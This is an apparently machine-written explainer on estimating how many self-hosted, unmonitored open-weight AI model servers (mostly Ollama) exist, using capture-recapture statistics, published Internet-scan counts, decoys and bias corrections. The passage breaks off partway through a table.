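# Estimating how many unmonitored AI deployments exist with capture-recapture statistics

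## What is being counted, and how overlap reveals what was missed

Capture-recapture statistics estimate the size of a population that nobody can count in full. The estimate comes from how often the same members turn up in separate observations. Ecologists have long used the method for fish and other animals, and epidemiologists use it for groups such as people who inject drugs. It may also help estimate how many AI models people run on their own machines, where the companies that made the models cannot monitor them.

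### Open-weight models and self-hosting

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download. Hosting sites can take a model down, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people who already have a copy can keep it, change it and upload it elsewhere.

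Self-hosting means running such a model on a machine the user owns or rents. Ollama, a widely used free program, makes this easy. Once the user installs it and downloads a model, it acts as a small server that receives prompts from other software and returns the model's answers. The model's developer takes no part in the exchange. Most reasons for self-hosting are ordinary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions sensitive data that must stay on the premises and places without a reliable Internet connection.

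These deployments are unmonitored only in the sense that no model provider's usage logs or abuse checks cover them. A hospital that hosts its own model may still log every request.

A company that serves a model through its own interface can watch how customers use it, limit the rate of requests and close accounts. Tse and colleagues write that after an open release, the developer can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. The model's risks are also harder to identify because nobody can easily track how far it has spread. Even good evidence of misuse is hard to interpret without knowing the total number of deployments. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers that answer requests from the public Internet, found at least 201 with standard instructions that strip out safety guardrails. That is about one in 900 of the hosts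 the researchers observed, but nobody knows what share it is of all Ollama servers.

Policymakers also need to know how many deployments of each kind there are, so they can estimate how many a rule would miss. Rules for model providers cover only the use that passes through those providers, and rules for cloud companies cover rented machines but not home computers.

### Addresses, machines, servers and operators

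An IP address is the number other computers use to send traffic to a machine. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and the newer one, IPv6, has vastly more. A port is a second number that directs the traffic to a particular program on the machine. Ollama uses port 11434 by default. A scan sends a short probe to one port at many addresses and records which reply. Modern tools can scan one port across the whole IPv4 system in less than an hour.

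A reply to a probe is weak evidence of a deployment. Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2016) note in *Beyond Counting* that firewalls and decoys sometimes reply for whole ranges of addresses with no machine behind them. A careful scan therefore follows the probe with a request that only the right program would answer properly.

The result is a list of addresses, which don't correspond one to one with machines. A home router normally shares one address among all the devices behind it, and Richter and colleagues describe some gateways that connect thousands. One machine can also appear under several addresses in a month, because many Internet providers reassign their customers' addresses after a fixed period, often a multiple of 24 hours. In Richter and colleagues' data, more than a quarter of the active addresses changed over 2015.

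A machine is also not the same as a server, since one computer can run several server programs on different ports. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 320,102 publicly accessible services across several server programs. SentinelLABS's study reports 175,108 Ollama hosts that appeared at least once in 293 days. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different things over different periods.

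Operators are the people or organisations who run the servers. One operator may have a hundred servers, and outsiders often cannot tell who the operator is. SentinelLABS could not determine even the type of network in 16 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the classification.

Suppose a hobbyist runs two Ollama servers on one desktop computer, on two ports, and the Internet provider changes the home's address every week. Four weekly scans of both ports will find four addresses and eight combinations of address and port, but there are only two servers, one machine and one operator. Someone measuring how much computing capacity is open to abuse would count servers or machines, while a registration rule would apply to operators. An estimate that doesn't specify what it counts can be wrong by a factor of several before any statistical error is added.

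### Three layers of the population

Self-hosted deployments fall into three layers, according to what a scan can learn about them.

The first layer consists of exposed servers that respond to scans. Published counts are of this layer and range from about a thousand to about 300,000.

The second layer consists of servers that are reachable in principle but that a given scan misses. The operator may have moved the program to an unusual port, the network may block the scanner, or the machine may be off during the scan. A server may also have only an IPv6 address, in a range far too large to probe address by address.

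Researchers have measured how many ordinary servers a scan misses. *On the Origin of Scanning* (2020) compares scans from seven networks in different parts of the world. A scan from a single network missed on average between 1.6 and 8.4 per cent of web servers using HTTP, and between 8.3 and 18.2 per cent of servers for SSH, a protocol for remote login. Blocking and lost packets were among the causes. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), a retrospective on a popular scanning tool, reports that sending only one probe misses about 2.7 per cent of web servers. It recommends scanning from two or three distant locations, because a second probe from the same place often gets lost as well.

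These losses are modest, but they come from comparing scans with one another, so they leave out any server that every scan missed. Scanners seldom have a true list of servers to check against. Web servers are also meant to be found, and a model server on a home computer that its owner switches off at night is probably missed more often.

No scan can reach the third layer. According to SentinelLABS, a newly installed Ollama listens only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, and changing one setting opens it to the Internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* instead describes Ollama as public by default. SentinelLABS's account is more specific, since it names the address and the setting. If it is right, a standard installation on a laptop never shows up in a scan. A server inside a company's private network doesn't either. Statisticians call such members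 of a population structural zeros, because their chance of capture is exactly zero.

The size of the two unseen layers is unknown for AI servers, but data on the Internet as a whole give some reason for caution. Richter and colleagues compared eight scans from October 2015 with a month of logs from a large content delivery network, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. Over 40 per cent of the roughly 950 million addresses in the combined data appeared only in the logs. The researchers attributed this mainly to shared addresses, firewalls and machines that respond only some of the time. They also acknowledged that a month of logs has an advantage over eight snapshots.

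The border between the second and third layers depends partly on the scans. If every scan probes only port 11434, the scans will miss a server on port 8080 just as they miss a laptop with no open port. Capture-recapture can estimate only the part of the second layer that the scans had some chance of finding.

### From overlap to an estimate

Capture-recapture estimates date back to at least 1787, according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, and animal ecologists adopted them more than a century later. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If most of the second batch are marked, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

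For servers, a first scan takes the place of the marking. Let scan A find *a* servers and scan B find *b*, with *m* servers in both, and let *N* be the unknown total. If every server had the same chance of turning up in scan A, then the share of B's servers that A had also found should be close to the share of all servers that A found:

*m* / *b* ≈ *a* / *N*

Solving for *N* gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, which Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, derive in the same way:

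estimate of *N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

If scan A finds 10,000 servers and scan B finds 9,000, with 6,000 in both, the estimated total is 10,000 × 9,000 / 6,000 = 15,000. Together the scans found 10,000 + 9,000 − 6,000 = 13,000 different servers, which leaves an estimated 2,000 that neither found.

| | In scan B | Not in scan B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scan A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Not in scan A | 3,000 | 2,000 (estimate) | 5,000 (estimate) |
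| Total | 9,000 | 6,000 (estimate) | 15,000 (estimate) |

In the table, scan B found 6,000 of the 10,000 servers in scan A, or 60 per cent. The method assumes that B also found 60 per cent of the servers that A missed. B found 3,000 of those, so A must have missed 5,000 in all, and neither scan found the remaining 2,000. The estimate depends on this assumption, which data from the two scans cannot confirm.

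The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the same two scans had 8,000 servers in common, the estimate would be 11,250, and if they had 3,000 in common, it would be 30,000.

Because the formula divides by *m*, chance errors in the overlap do not cancel out. Imagine a population of 1,500 and two small scans that find 100 and 90 servers. The expected overlap is 6. If it happens to be 3, the estimate doubles to 3,000; if it happens to be 9, the estimate falls only to 1,000. On average the estimator therefore comes out too high, and with no overlap at all it gives no answer. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

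estimate of *N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the small scans with an overlap of 6, this gives 1,312 instead of 1,500. For the large scans it gives 14,999.7, so the correction hardly matters. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) reviews the properties of both formulas. Chapman's version tends to underestimate the population, but only very slightly unless the expected overlap is small. Chapman proved that no estimator is unbiased for every combination of population and sample sizes.

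Random error shrinks quickly as the overlap grows. Berenberg and Bagrow use a close relative of these estimators, due to Webster and Kemp, whose variance is

(*a* − *m* + 1)(*b* − *m* + 1)(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m*²(*m* − 1))

The standard error, the square root of this variance, is about 71 servers for the two large scans, which gives a conventional 95 per cent interval of roughly 14,860 to 15,140. For the two small scans it is about 640, nearly half the estimate. Internet scans usually produce thousands of matches, so their intervals will look narrow. But these intervals account only for chance variation, and they are valid only if the model behind the formula is correct.

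Network researchers have applied this kind of reasoning to the Internet. Zander and colleagues, whose work Richter and colleagues discuss, combined nine data sets and estimated that there were 1.2 billion active IPv4 addresses in 2014. Richter and colleagues then observed 1.2 billion in their logs throughout 2015. The agreement is encouraging, although both figures refer to addresses, not machines.

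### The four assumptions

The two-scan estimate needs four conditions, and AI servers put each of them under strain.

- The population is closed, meaning that no member joins or leaves between the scans. People start and abandon model servers all the time, and 36 per cent of the hosts in SentinelLABS's data appeared only once in 293 days.
- Every member has the same capture probability. A rented cloud server that runs day and night is much easier to find than a home computer that is on for an hour in the evening.
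- The captures are independent, so that turning up in scan A does not change a server's chance of turning up in scan B. A network that blocks one well-known scanner is likely to block another.
- The matching is correct: the analyst recognises a server that appears in both scans and never takes two servers for one. Address churn can make the same server look like a new one.

Few populations satisfy all four conditions. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* easily met the first, because people who died in that period could not later leave the population being counted. Matching was harder because one of the two sources was anonymous, so the researchers could hardly check the links between them.

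The estimate tends to be too high when the first or fourth condition fails. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a survey of seven Cambodian cities, warns that the result would be inflated if children moved in or out between two counts, or if the researchers counted some children twice without noticing. If 1,000 of the 6,000 servers common to both scans change address in between, the analyst sees only 5,000 matches and estimates 18,000 servers, which is 3,000 too many.

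Dependence more often makes the estimate too small instead, because positive dependence raises the overlap between lists. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* deals with two lists of patients in which a case on one list may have been more likely to appear on the other. Two scanners that find the same easy servers and are blocked by the same firewalls would have this problem. Churn and dependence can both affect the same estimate, and there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

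The French researchers looked for unequal capture by comparing the age, sex and region of the people in each source. An analyst could compare two scans by country and type of network. A clear difference would suggest unequal capture, but similar profiles would not rule it out, since both scans might favour the same kind of server. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains that an analyst with only two sources cannot test whether they are independent, and needs at least a third.

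## Counts of exposed AI servers from Internet scans

Several organisations search for exposed AI servers, so the lists that capture-recapture needs are available. But the counts they published between April 2025 and November 2026 range from 1,139 to about 300,000 for Ollama alone. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted, how long they counted and which methods they used.

### Seven published counts

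Some organisations run their own scans. Others query a search engine for Internet-connected machines, such as Shodan, Censys or FOFA. The companies behind these search engines scan the Internet continuously and index the replies, so researchers can get a list of addresses without probing any machines themselves.

*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) used FOFA. It is the journal version of *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, which reports 320,102 services, 155,423 of them Ollama. Cisco queried Shodan and found 1,139 Ollama servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) uses one day of the company's scans. Censys also worked with SentinelLABS on the study of 175,108 hosts, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January.

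LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reports results from a search tool that runs continuously. The highest figure appears in *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning about a flaw in Ollama from the security company Cyera. The most recent figure comes from a scan by Rapid7, another security company. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) summarises that scan in German.

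| Date | Source | Ollama count | What the figure covers | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | 155,423 | Services that FOFA identifies as Ollama | FOFA's index on 20 April |
| September 2025 | Cisco | 1,139 | Servers that Shodan lists, found mainly by default port and Ollama's name in the reply | Shodan's index |
| September 2025 | Censys | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | Hosts with Ollama on any port | One day |
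| January 2026 | SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Hosts that appeared at least once | 293 days |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers that require no login | Current results of continuous scanning |
| May 2026 | Cyera | About 300,000 | Internet-facing servers | None given |
| November 2026 | Rapid7, in KIberblick | 7,675 | Open servers whose model lists Rapid7 examined | One day, 10 November |

Cyera's figure is the hardest to use because the company gives no method, scan date or source for it. Readers can't tell whether it is a snapshot, a running total or a number from someone else's index.

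Cyera also describes Ollama as public by default, while SentinelLABS describes it as local-only. KIberblick cites Ollama's documentation for the local-only default and adds a detail that may explain the disagreement. Many people run Ollama inside Docker, a program that packages software to run the same way on any machine. Ollama's own example command for Docker makes the port reachable from outside, and a common Linux firewall tool does not block it. The ordinary installer and the Docker example therefore have different defaults. An operator who copies the example onto a rented server may expose the server without changing any Ollama settings.

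### One day against 293 days

Censys found 21,100 hosts in one day, while SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 over 293 days. This is the largest gap between counts that has a clear explanation. The one-day count includes only servers that were online and reachable that day, while the 293-day total also includes servers that have since disappeared and can count the same server several times if its address changes.

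SentinelLABS reports 7.23 million observations across 130 countries and 4,032 networks, distributed very unevenly among the hosts. The 36 per cent of hosts that appeared only once accounted for less than 1 per cent of the observations, while the 13 per cent seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 per cent. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction and division.

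| Times seen | Hosts | Share of hosts | Observations | Share of observations | Average per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 63,000 | 36% | 63,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 2 to 100 | 89,000 | 51% | 1.7 million | 23% | 19 |
| More than 100 | 23,000 | 13% | 5.5 million | 76% | 241 |

The scans detected each host 41 times on average. If all the hosts had been online throughout and equally easy to find, almost none would have been detected only once, but about 63,000 were. Some of these probably existed for a few hours, some changed address, and some were online the whole time but hard to reach. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, but they can be used to calculate a lower bound on the number of hosts that the scans missed.

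The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. Each host seen on a day contributes at least one observation, so the average day had at most about 24,700 different hosts. That is close to the 21,100 hosts in Censys's one-day count before the company removed likely decoys. The running total and the daily count probably describe much the same population, and the running total is about seven times larger because it covers a longer period.

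The choice of time window also changes what kind of server seems typical. By one classification, 56 per cent of SentinelLABS's hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home Internet providers. LeakIX, which counted servers that were online at the time, describes its finds as cloud deployments, not hobbyist setups on home networks. That description is too sweeping, because the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of its 12,269 servers. Still, home servers should make up a larger share of a running total than of a count taken at one time, because a home server that gets a new address every week could be counted about 42 times in 293 days, while a cloud server that keeps the same address is counted once.

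SentinelLABS's data on the machines' behaviour fit this explanation. Servers at small cloud companies tended to stay online and to have a model loaded when scanned. Those on home and telecom networks stored more models on average but were less often running one. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that were online 87 per cent of the time on average and ran 1.8 models each. These hosts matter far more than the 63,000 that appeared once when estimating how much computing power strangers could use on an ordinary day.

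### Ports and search indexes

Cisco and Censys published their counts in the same month, but Censys's lower figure is nine times Cisco's. One reason is the choice of port. Censys scans all 65,535 ports and found over a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than 11434. Some were on common web ports such as 80, 443 and 8080. Others were on ports close to 11434, such as 11435, or on apparently random ports, which Censys interpreted as attempts to hide the servers.

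Cisco searched mainly for the default port and lists this as a limitation, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Three-quarters of 10,600 is about 8,000, which is still seven times Cisco's 1,139.

The rest must come from Shodan's coverage, the way Shodan recognises programs, or Cisco's own tool. Cisco mentions the first two, saying that Shodan may not have reached a server, the server's owner may have opted out of scans, or a web proxy may have removed Ollama's name from the reply. The third is a guess, prompted by Cisco's report that its tool found over 1,000 of the 1,139 servers in its first ten minutes. This could mean that the tool had already found nearly everything Shodan held, or that it retrieved only part of a longer list of results.

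FOFA's index has the opposite problem, because its count seems too high. Hou and colleagues give an example query that searches for Ollama on port 11434, but only 32,355 of the 155,423 Ollama services they counted (21 per cent) were on that port, so the final query must have been broader. The ten busiest ports in the whole data set account for about 44,000 of the Ollama services, which leaves more than 111,000 on other ports. In Censys's data, by contrast, most Ollama servers were on the default port, 11434.

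Stale entries may account for part of the excess. If a search engine keeps an address for months after its last reply, its count on any one day can include servers that have since gone offline. Hou and colleagues later sent requests without a login to a random sample of the services, and Ollama servers answered a little over 35 per cent of those requests. A live server can also reject a request or fail to answer it, so the response rate does not show how many servers had gone offline, but it also does not confirm that all 155,423 were online at the same time.

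### Decoys

Honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to attract and record intruders, are a serious problem for these counts because they are designed to be found. Over half of the hosts in Censys's one-day count were in a single Amazon network. More than 70 per cent of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more different services, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26. A machine that seems to run dozens of unrelated programs is probably imitating them, and Censys suspects that Amazon set up some of these hosts itself to study threats.

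Censys then dropped every host with more than 45 services, which cut the count from 21,100 to about 10,600. The cut-off is a judgement. It may remove a real server that runs many programs, and it will keep a decoy that imitates only one.

In late October 2026 Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, put 14 decoys of the second kind online, each imitating Ollama or one of two other AI server programs. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three-quarters of the requests were only for information such as model lists and version numbers, which surveys also use to recognise servers. The decoys were online when Rapid7 ran its scan on 10 November, so its count may include some of them. Fourteen decoys make little difference to a count of thousands, but nobody knows how many other people run decoys. According to Ransomfeed's *I server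 Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that exposure statistics should leave out likely decoys.

Decoys may also explain much of FOFA's high count. Amazon's networks hold 88,257 of the 320,102 services in Hou and colleagues' data, and Censys found most of the Amazon hosts on non-default ports, where most of FOFA's Ollama entries also are. Hou and colleagues checked samples by hand and found an average false positive rate of 2.8 per cent. But they were checking whether a reply matched the program they were looking for, and a good decoy's reply would match too.

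If three-quarters of the real servers in FOFA's index were on the default port, as in Censys's data, the 32,355 entries on that port would imply about 43,000 real servers in all. This rough estimate is much lower than 155,423 but still four times Censys's filtered count five months later, so decoys on non-default ports cannot explain the whole difference.

Decoys inflate a capture-recapture estimate and also make the scans look more thorough than they are. Suppose there are 10,000 real servers and each of two independent scans finds half of them. The overlap is 2,500, and the two-scan formula correctly gives 5,000 × 5,000 / 2,500 = 10,000. Now add 10,000 decoys that both scans always find. Each scan has 15,000 hosts, the overlap is 12,500, and the estimate is 18,000, which is 8,000 more than the number of real servers. It also implies that the scans missed only 500 hosts, when they missed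 2,500 real servers. An analyst therefore has to remove the decoys before calculating the estimate, because subtracting them afterwards would leave only 8,000.

### Logins, idle servers and relays

Some counts include only servers that anyone can use without a login. This restriction matters little for Ollama, which has no built-in login. LeakIX traces requests for one back to October 2023 and quotes Ollama's founder recommending a separate proxy program instead, but few operators seem to follow this advice. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, of which only 2 per cent asked for a login at the web server. The true share is probably higher, because a login page can hide which program is behind it, and a scanner would then not recognise the server as AI.

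Requiring a server to answer a prompt before it counts makes a much bigger difference, shrinking both counts by a factor of five to seven. Cisco sent a simple test question to its 1,139 servers and found that 214 were serving a live model. The others accepted connections but had no model running. Censys sent two questions to each of its 10,600 servers and got at least one answer from about 1,500.

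The stricter standard, which requires a server to answer a test prompt, can miss real deployments. A slow home computer may not answer before the scan times out, and a server with no model loaded during the scan may load one that evening. A test prompt also uses the owner's electricity and processor time, which is one reason a survey might prefer to read only the list of models. Test prompts don't reliably expose decoys either. Some visitors to Lenhard's decoys asked a riddle about a farmer's sheep and changed the numbers each time, which would expose a decoy that gave canned answers but not one connected to a real model.

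A server that only relays prompts to a model on someone else's machine is not self-hosted. It is not unmonitored either, because the company that runs the model can log its use. Ollama can forward prompts to models in the Ollama company's own cloud, which carry the tag ":cloud" in the server's list of models. KIberblick reports that 79 per cent of the servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one such model. A server that lists a cloud model but also stores a model of its own does count as a self-hosted deployment, even if its owner mostly uses the cloud.

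The published share does not separate servers that only relay requests to cloud models from those that also have local models. About 6,100 of the 7,675 servers listed a cloud model, and 1,600 did not. If all 6,100 were only relays, just the other 1,600 would qualify as self-hosted, minus any with no model at all. If all 6,100 also had local models, nearly all 7,675 could qualify.

The upper end seems more plausible, because a listed cloud model is weak evidence of a relay. Cloud models work only if the server's owner has signed in to an Ollama account, and Rapid7 did not send the prompts that would have shown which owners had signed in. Strangers can also add entries to an open server's list, and more than half of the servers showed signs that a stranger had accessed them. The simplest rule would be to count a server if its list includes at least one model without the cloud tag. The example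 list printed by Hou and colleagues gives each model's name and file size, so a scanner could apply this rule without sending a prompt.

### Wider counts of AI software

Relays are an even bigger problem in counts that go beyond Ollama. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 Internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from roughly 164,000 in October 2025. Nearly 114,000 of the July systems ran n8n, which automates office tasks and can connect AI agents to other programs. An n8n system may call a hosted model, a local one or none. More than 54,000 were control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that users link to their personal accounts. Neither product is a model server, yet together they make up almost two-thirds of the total.

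The 63 per cent increase in nine months that leads Censys's (2026) annual report therefore does not measure the growth of self-hosted models. OpenClaw alone could account for up to half of it, since it became popular only around January 2026, under an earlier name. The rise does seem to be real, and a general improvement in Censys's scanner is unlikely to explain it. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, notes that the number of exposed industrial control systems rose by only 4 per cent in the same report.

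Hou and colleagues' 320,102 services are similarly mixed. Besides Ollama, they include 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a web page for chatting with models, and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for all sorts of work. Open WebUI can connect to Ollama or to a hosted GPT model. Someone who exposes both Ollama and Open WebUI on one machine therefore appears twice, and the count also includes people who use Open WebUI only with a hosted model, even though they run no model themselves. The researchers also found 6,206 services under the name of one obscure website, all behind two IP addresses.

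Intruder, a security company, searched for servers by domain name instead of by IP address. It looked through public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption, picked out names beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm", and collected just over two million hosts to scan. This approach can find a model server behind an ordinary web address that a scan of port 11434 would miss. But it would miss most of what the other scans find, since 96 per cent of the Ollama entries in FOFA's data had no domain name. A list built from names and a list built from addresses may therefore overlap very little, even if each includes most of the servers its method can reach, and a naive two-list estimate would then be far too high.

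### From counts to an estimate

The counts are fairly close together, at 10,600, 12,269 and 7,675, if we exclude the running total, the FOFA index, Cisco's small sample and Cyera's unexplained figure. An undated Malware Patrol post gives a similar figure of over 14,000. It is therefore reasonable to say that a single survey in 2025 or 2026 typically found around 10,000 open Ollama servers after excluding obvious decoys. Rapid7's November count was lower than LeakIX's February count, but the two organisations used different scanners, so the difference does not show that the number of servers fell.

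Similar counts also do not show that the surveys found nearly everything, because scanners with the same blind spots would produce similar counts too. If Censys missed 18.2 per cent of servers, the highest average rate for a single network in *On the Origin of Scanning*, its filtered count of 10,600 would imply a total of about 13,000, still far below 155,000 or 300,000. This correction is uncertain because the rate dates from 2020 and applies to SSH servers, not to models on home computers.

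A comparison by country gives another reason for caution.

| Country | Cisco, September 2025 | LeakIX, February 2026 | Rapid7, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.6% | 14.9% | 14.3% |
| China | 22.5% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| Germany | 8.9% | 11.1% | 17.0% |

The American share in Cisco's data is more than twice the share in the two later surveys. The population may have changed between surveys, Cisco's list may contain more decoys in American data centres, or Shodan may detect American servers better. The LeakIX and Rapid7 figures are close for the United States and China but not for Germany. Because the surveys were months apart, nobody can separate real change from differences between scanners.

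SentinelLABS, Censys, Cisco and LeakIX report how many servers they found, but none of them estimates how many it missed. Nobody else can estimate this from their totals alone, because the two-list formula also requires the number of servers on both lists. If Censys's 10,600 and LeakIX's 12,269 came from the same day, the estimated total would be about 14,500 with 9,000 servers on both lists, but about 26,000 with only 5,000 on both.

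Some of the material for measuring overlap is already available. LeakIX lets users search its results, and Hou and colleagues have put their research materials online. Cisco suggests that future work combine Shodan with Censys, ZoomEye (a similar search engine) and custom scans to find more servers. This would also show how many servers each pair of sources has in common. The sources would have to cover the same few days, because matching FOFA's index from April 2025 to LeakIX's results from February 2026 would mostly measure how many servers had kept the same address for ten months.

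## Servers that are harder to find than others

If one organisation scanned the same addresses once a day for a week, every server it found would have a capture history with seven entries, each a hit or a miss. An analyst can use these histories to relax the assumption that all servers are equally easy to find. But the histories leave out any server that every scan missed, and very different guesses about those servers can fit the histories equally well.

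### Models for a closed population

Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978) set out the standard models in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, a monograph for wildlife biologists. All the models assume a closed population in which no animal loses its mark. They differ in what the capture probability depends on.

| Model | What the capture probability depends on | Example from scanning |
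|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | Identical servers and identical scans |
| Mt | The occasion | The scanner's own connection loses more packets on one day |
| Mb | Whether the member has already had a first capture | An operator notices the scan and blocks the scanner |
| Mh | The member | A cloud server is always on, a home computer only in the evening |

The two-scan formula belongs to model Mt. One scan may be more thorough than the other, as long as each treats all servers alike. Cheng and colleagues give the version for any number of scans. If the scans find *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ servers, and *r* different servers between them, the estimate of *N* is the solution of

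1 − *r*/*N* = (1 − *n*₁/*N*) × (1 − *n*₂/*N*) × … × (1 − *n*ₖ/*N*)

The left side is the share of servers that no scan found, and the right side is the product of the shares that each scan missed. If three scans each find 5,000 servers and together find 8,750 different ones, the estimate is 10,000. Each scan then misses half of the servers, and an eighth of them, or 1,250, appear in none of the three scans.

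Model Mb needs a different calculation. Suppose a scan has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of 10,000 servers. The first scan finds 5,000, and half of their operators notice and block the scanner. The second scan finds 2,500 of the servers that the first scan missed, but only 1,250 of those that the first scan found. The two-scan formula gives 5,000 × 3,750 / 1,250 = 15,000, which is 5,000 too many.

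Otis and colleagues avoid this error by using only first captures. New finds fell from 5,000 to 2,500, so each scan must find half of the servers that are still unknown, and the total is 5,000 / 0.5 = 10,000. What operators do after their servers are first found no longer affects the estimate. But the method needs a clear fall in new finds, which a steady supply of new AI servers would hide.

The estimate can be far off if a first capture changes the chance of later ones. Otis and colleagues simulated 100 animals whose chance of capture fell from 20 to 5 per cent after the first capture, and the Mt estimate averaged 299. When the chance rose to 50 per cent instead, the estimate averaged 72. A search engine that rechecked known servers more often than other addresses would also make the estimate too low.

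Real scans probably involve all three kinds of variation at once. The 1978 monograph also describes the combinations, but it contains no estimator for any combination that includes variation by occasion.

### Why unequal capture makes the estimate too small

Differences between servers are harder to account for than differences between scans, because an analyst can see how many servers each scan found but not how easy each server was to find.

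Suppose there are 10,000 servers, half in the cloud and half on home computers, and each scan has a 90 per cent chance of finding a cloud server and a 10 per cent chance of finding one on a home computer. Each scan then finds 4,500 + 500 = 5,000 servers. Two scans have 4,050 + 50 = 4,100 servers in common, so together they find 5,900. The two-scan formula estimates a total of 5,000 × 5,000 / 4,100 = 6,098, which implies that the scans missed about 200 servers, when they missed 4,100. The estimate is too low because the second scan mostly finds the easy servers again, and the large overlap makes the first scan look thorough.

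The same thing happens with any spread of capture probabilities. If *p* is a server's capture probability, each scan finds on average *N* × mean(*p*) servers, and the overlap is *N* × mean(*p*²). In a large population the estimate is therefore close to

*N* × mean(*p*)² / mean(*p*²) = *N* / (1 + *c*²)

where *c* is the standard deviation of *p* divided by its mean. The result equals *N* only when *c* is zero, meaning that all servers are equally easy to find. In the example the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so *c* is 0.8 and the estimate is 10,000 / 1.64 = 6,098.

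More scans do not necessarily solve the problem. Otis and colleagues simulated five capture occasions for 400 animals, of which 200 had a capture probability of 0.05, 100 had 0.15 and 100 had 0.50. The Mt estimate averaged 228. A jackknife estimator designed for model Mh, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers of animals caught once, twice and so on, averaged 331. This was closer to the true 400, but the estimator's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained 400 in only 18 per cent of the runs.

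The estimate is too low only if the same servers are easy to find in every scan. If the second scanner in the cloud example had a 10 per cent chance of finding a cloud server and a 90 per cent chance of finding a home computer, the overlap would be 900 and the estimate 27,778. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), assuming equal capture probabilities may bias an estimate in arbitrary ways. The direction of the error is more predictable when one organisation repeats its own scans, because firewalls and switched-off computers tend to hide the same servers each time.

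### A lower bound from servers seen once and twice

Chao (1987) found a way to use such data without knowing how the capture probabilities vary. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* derives a minimum for the number of members that a survey missed. Let *f*₁ be the number seen exactly once, *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice and *f*₀ the unknown number never seen. Then, on average,

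*f*₀ ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

To see why, suppose first that all servers are alike and that a long series of scans finds each one λ times on average. If a single scan has only a small chance of finding a given server, the number of sightings follows a Poisson distribution. The probabilities of zero, one and two sightings are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2, so the expected counts satisfy

*f*₁ / *f*₀ = λ and 2*f*₂ / *f*₁ = λ

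Setting the two ratios equal gives *f*₀ = *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) exactly.

When λ differs between servers, *f*₁ / *f*₀ is the average λ of the servers never seen, and 2*f*₂ / *f*₁ is the average λ of those seen once. Servers seen once are on average easier to find than servers never seen, so 2*f*₂ / *f*₁ is the larger ratio, and *f*₀ must be at least *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). Chao proves this with Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

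The Poisson approximation is poor with only a few scans. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) gives a version for *T* scans, which multiplies the bound by (*T* − 1)/*T*. This halves the bound for two scans and lowers it by 1% for a hundred.

The bound can be far below the true number of uncaught animals. In the simulated population of 400 animals, five sampling occasions should produce an average of 95.5 animals caught once and 49.4 caught twice. The corrected bound is then 4/5 × 95.5² / (2 × 49.4), or about 74, while the expected number of uncaught animals is 202. Chao recommends at least five occasions and found that the formula works best as an estimate when most captured animals are caught only once or twice. When many are caught more often, it gives only a minimum.

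Ecologists also use the inequality to estimate how many species a survey missed, as Chao and Colwell (2017) describe in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*. Rare species are like servers with a low capture probability.

### Different populations with the same data

Suppose two scans find 500 servers once and 250 twice. A population of 1,000 servers, each with a capture probability of 0.5, would produce these counts. A population of 2,000 would produce the same counts if 73.5 per cent of the servers had a capture probability of 0.1 and the rest had a capture probability of 0.667.

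| Population | Seen twice | Seen once | Never seen |
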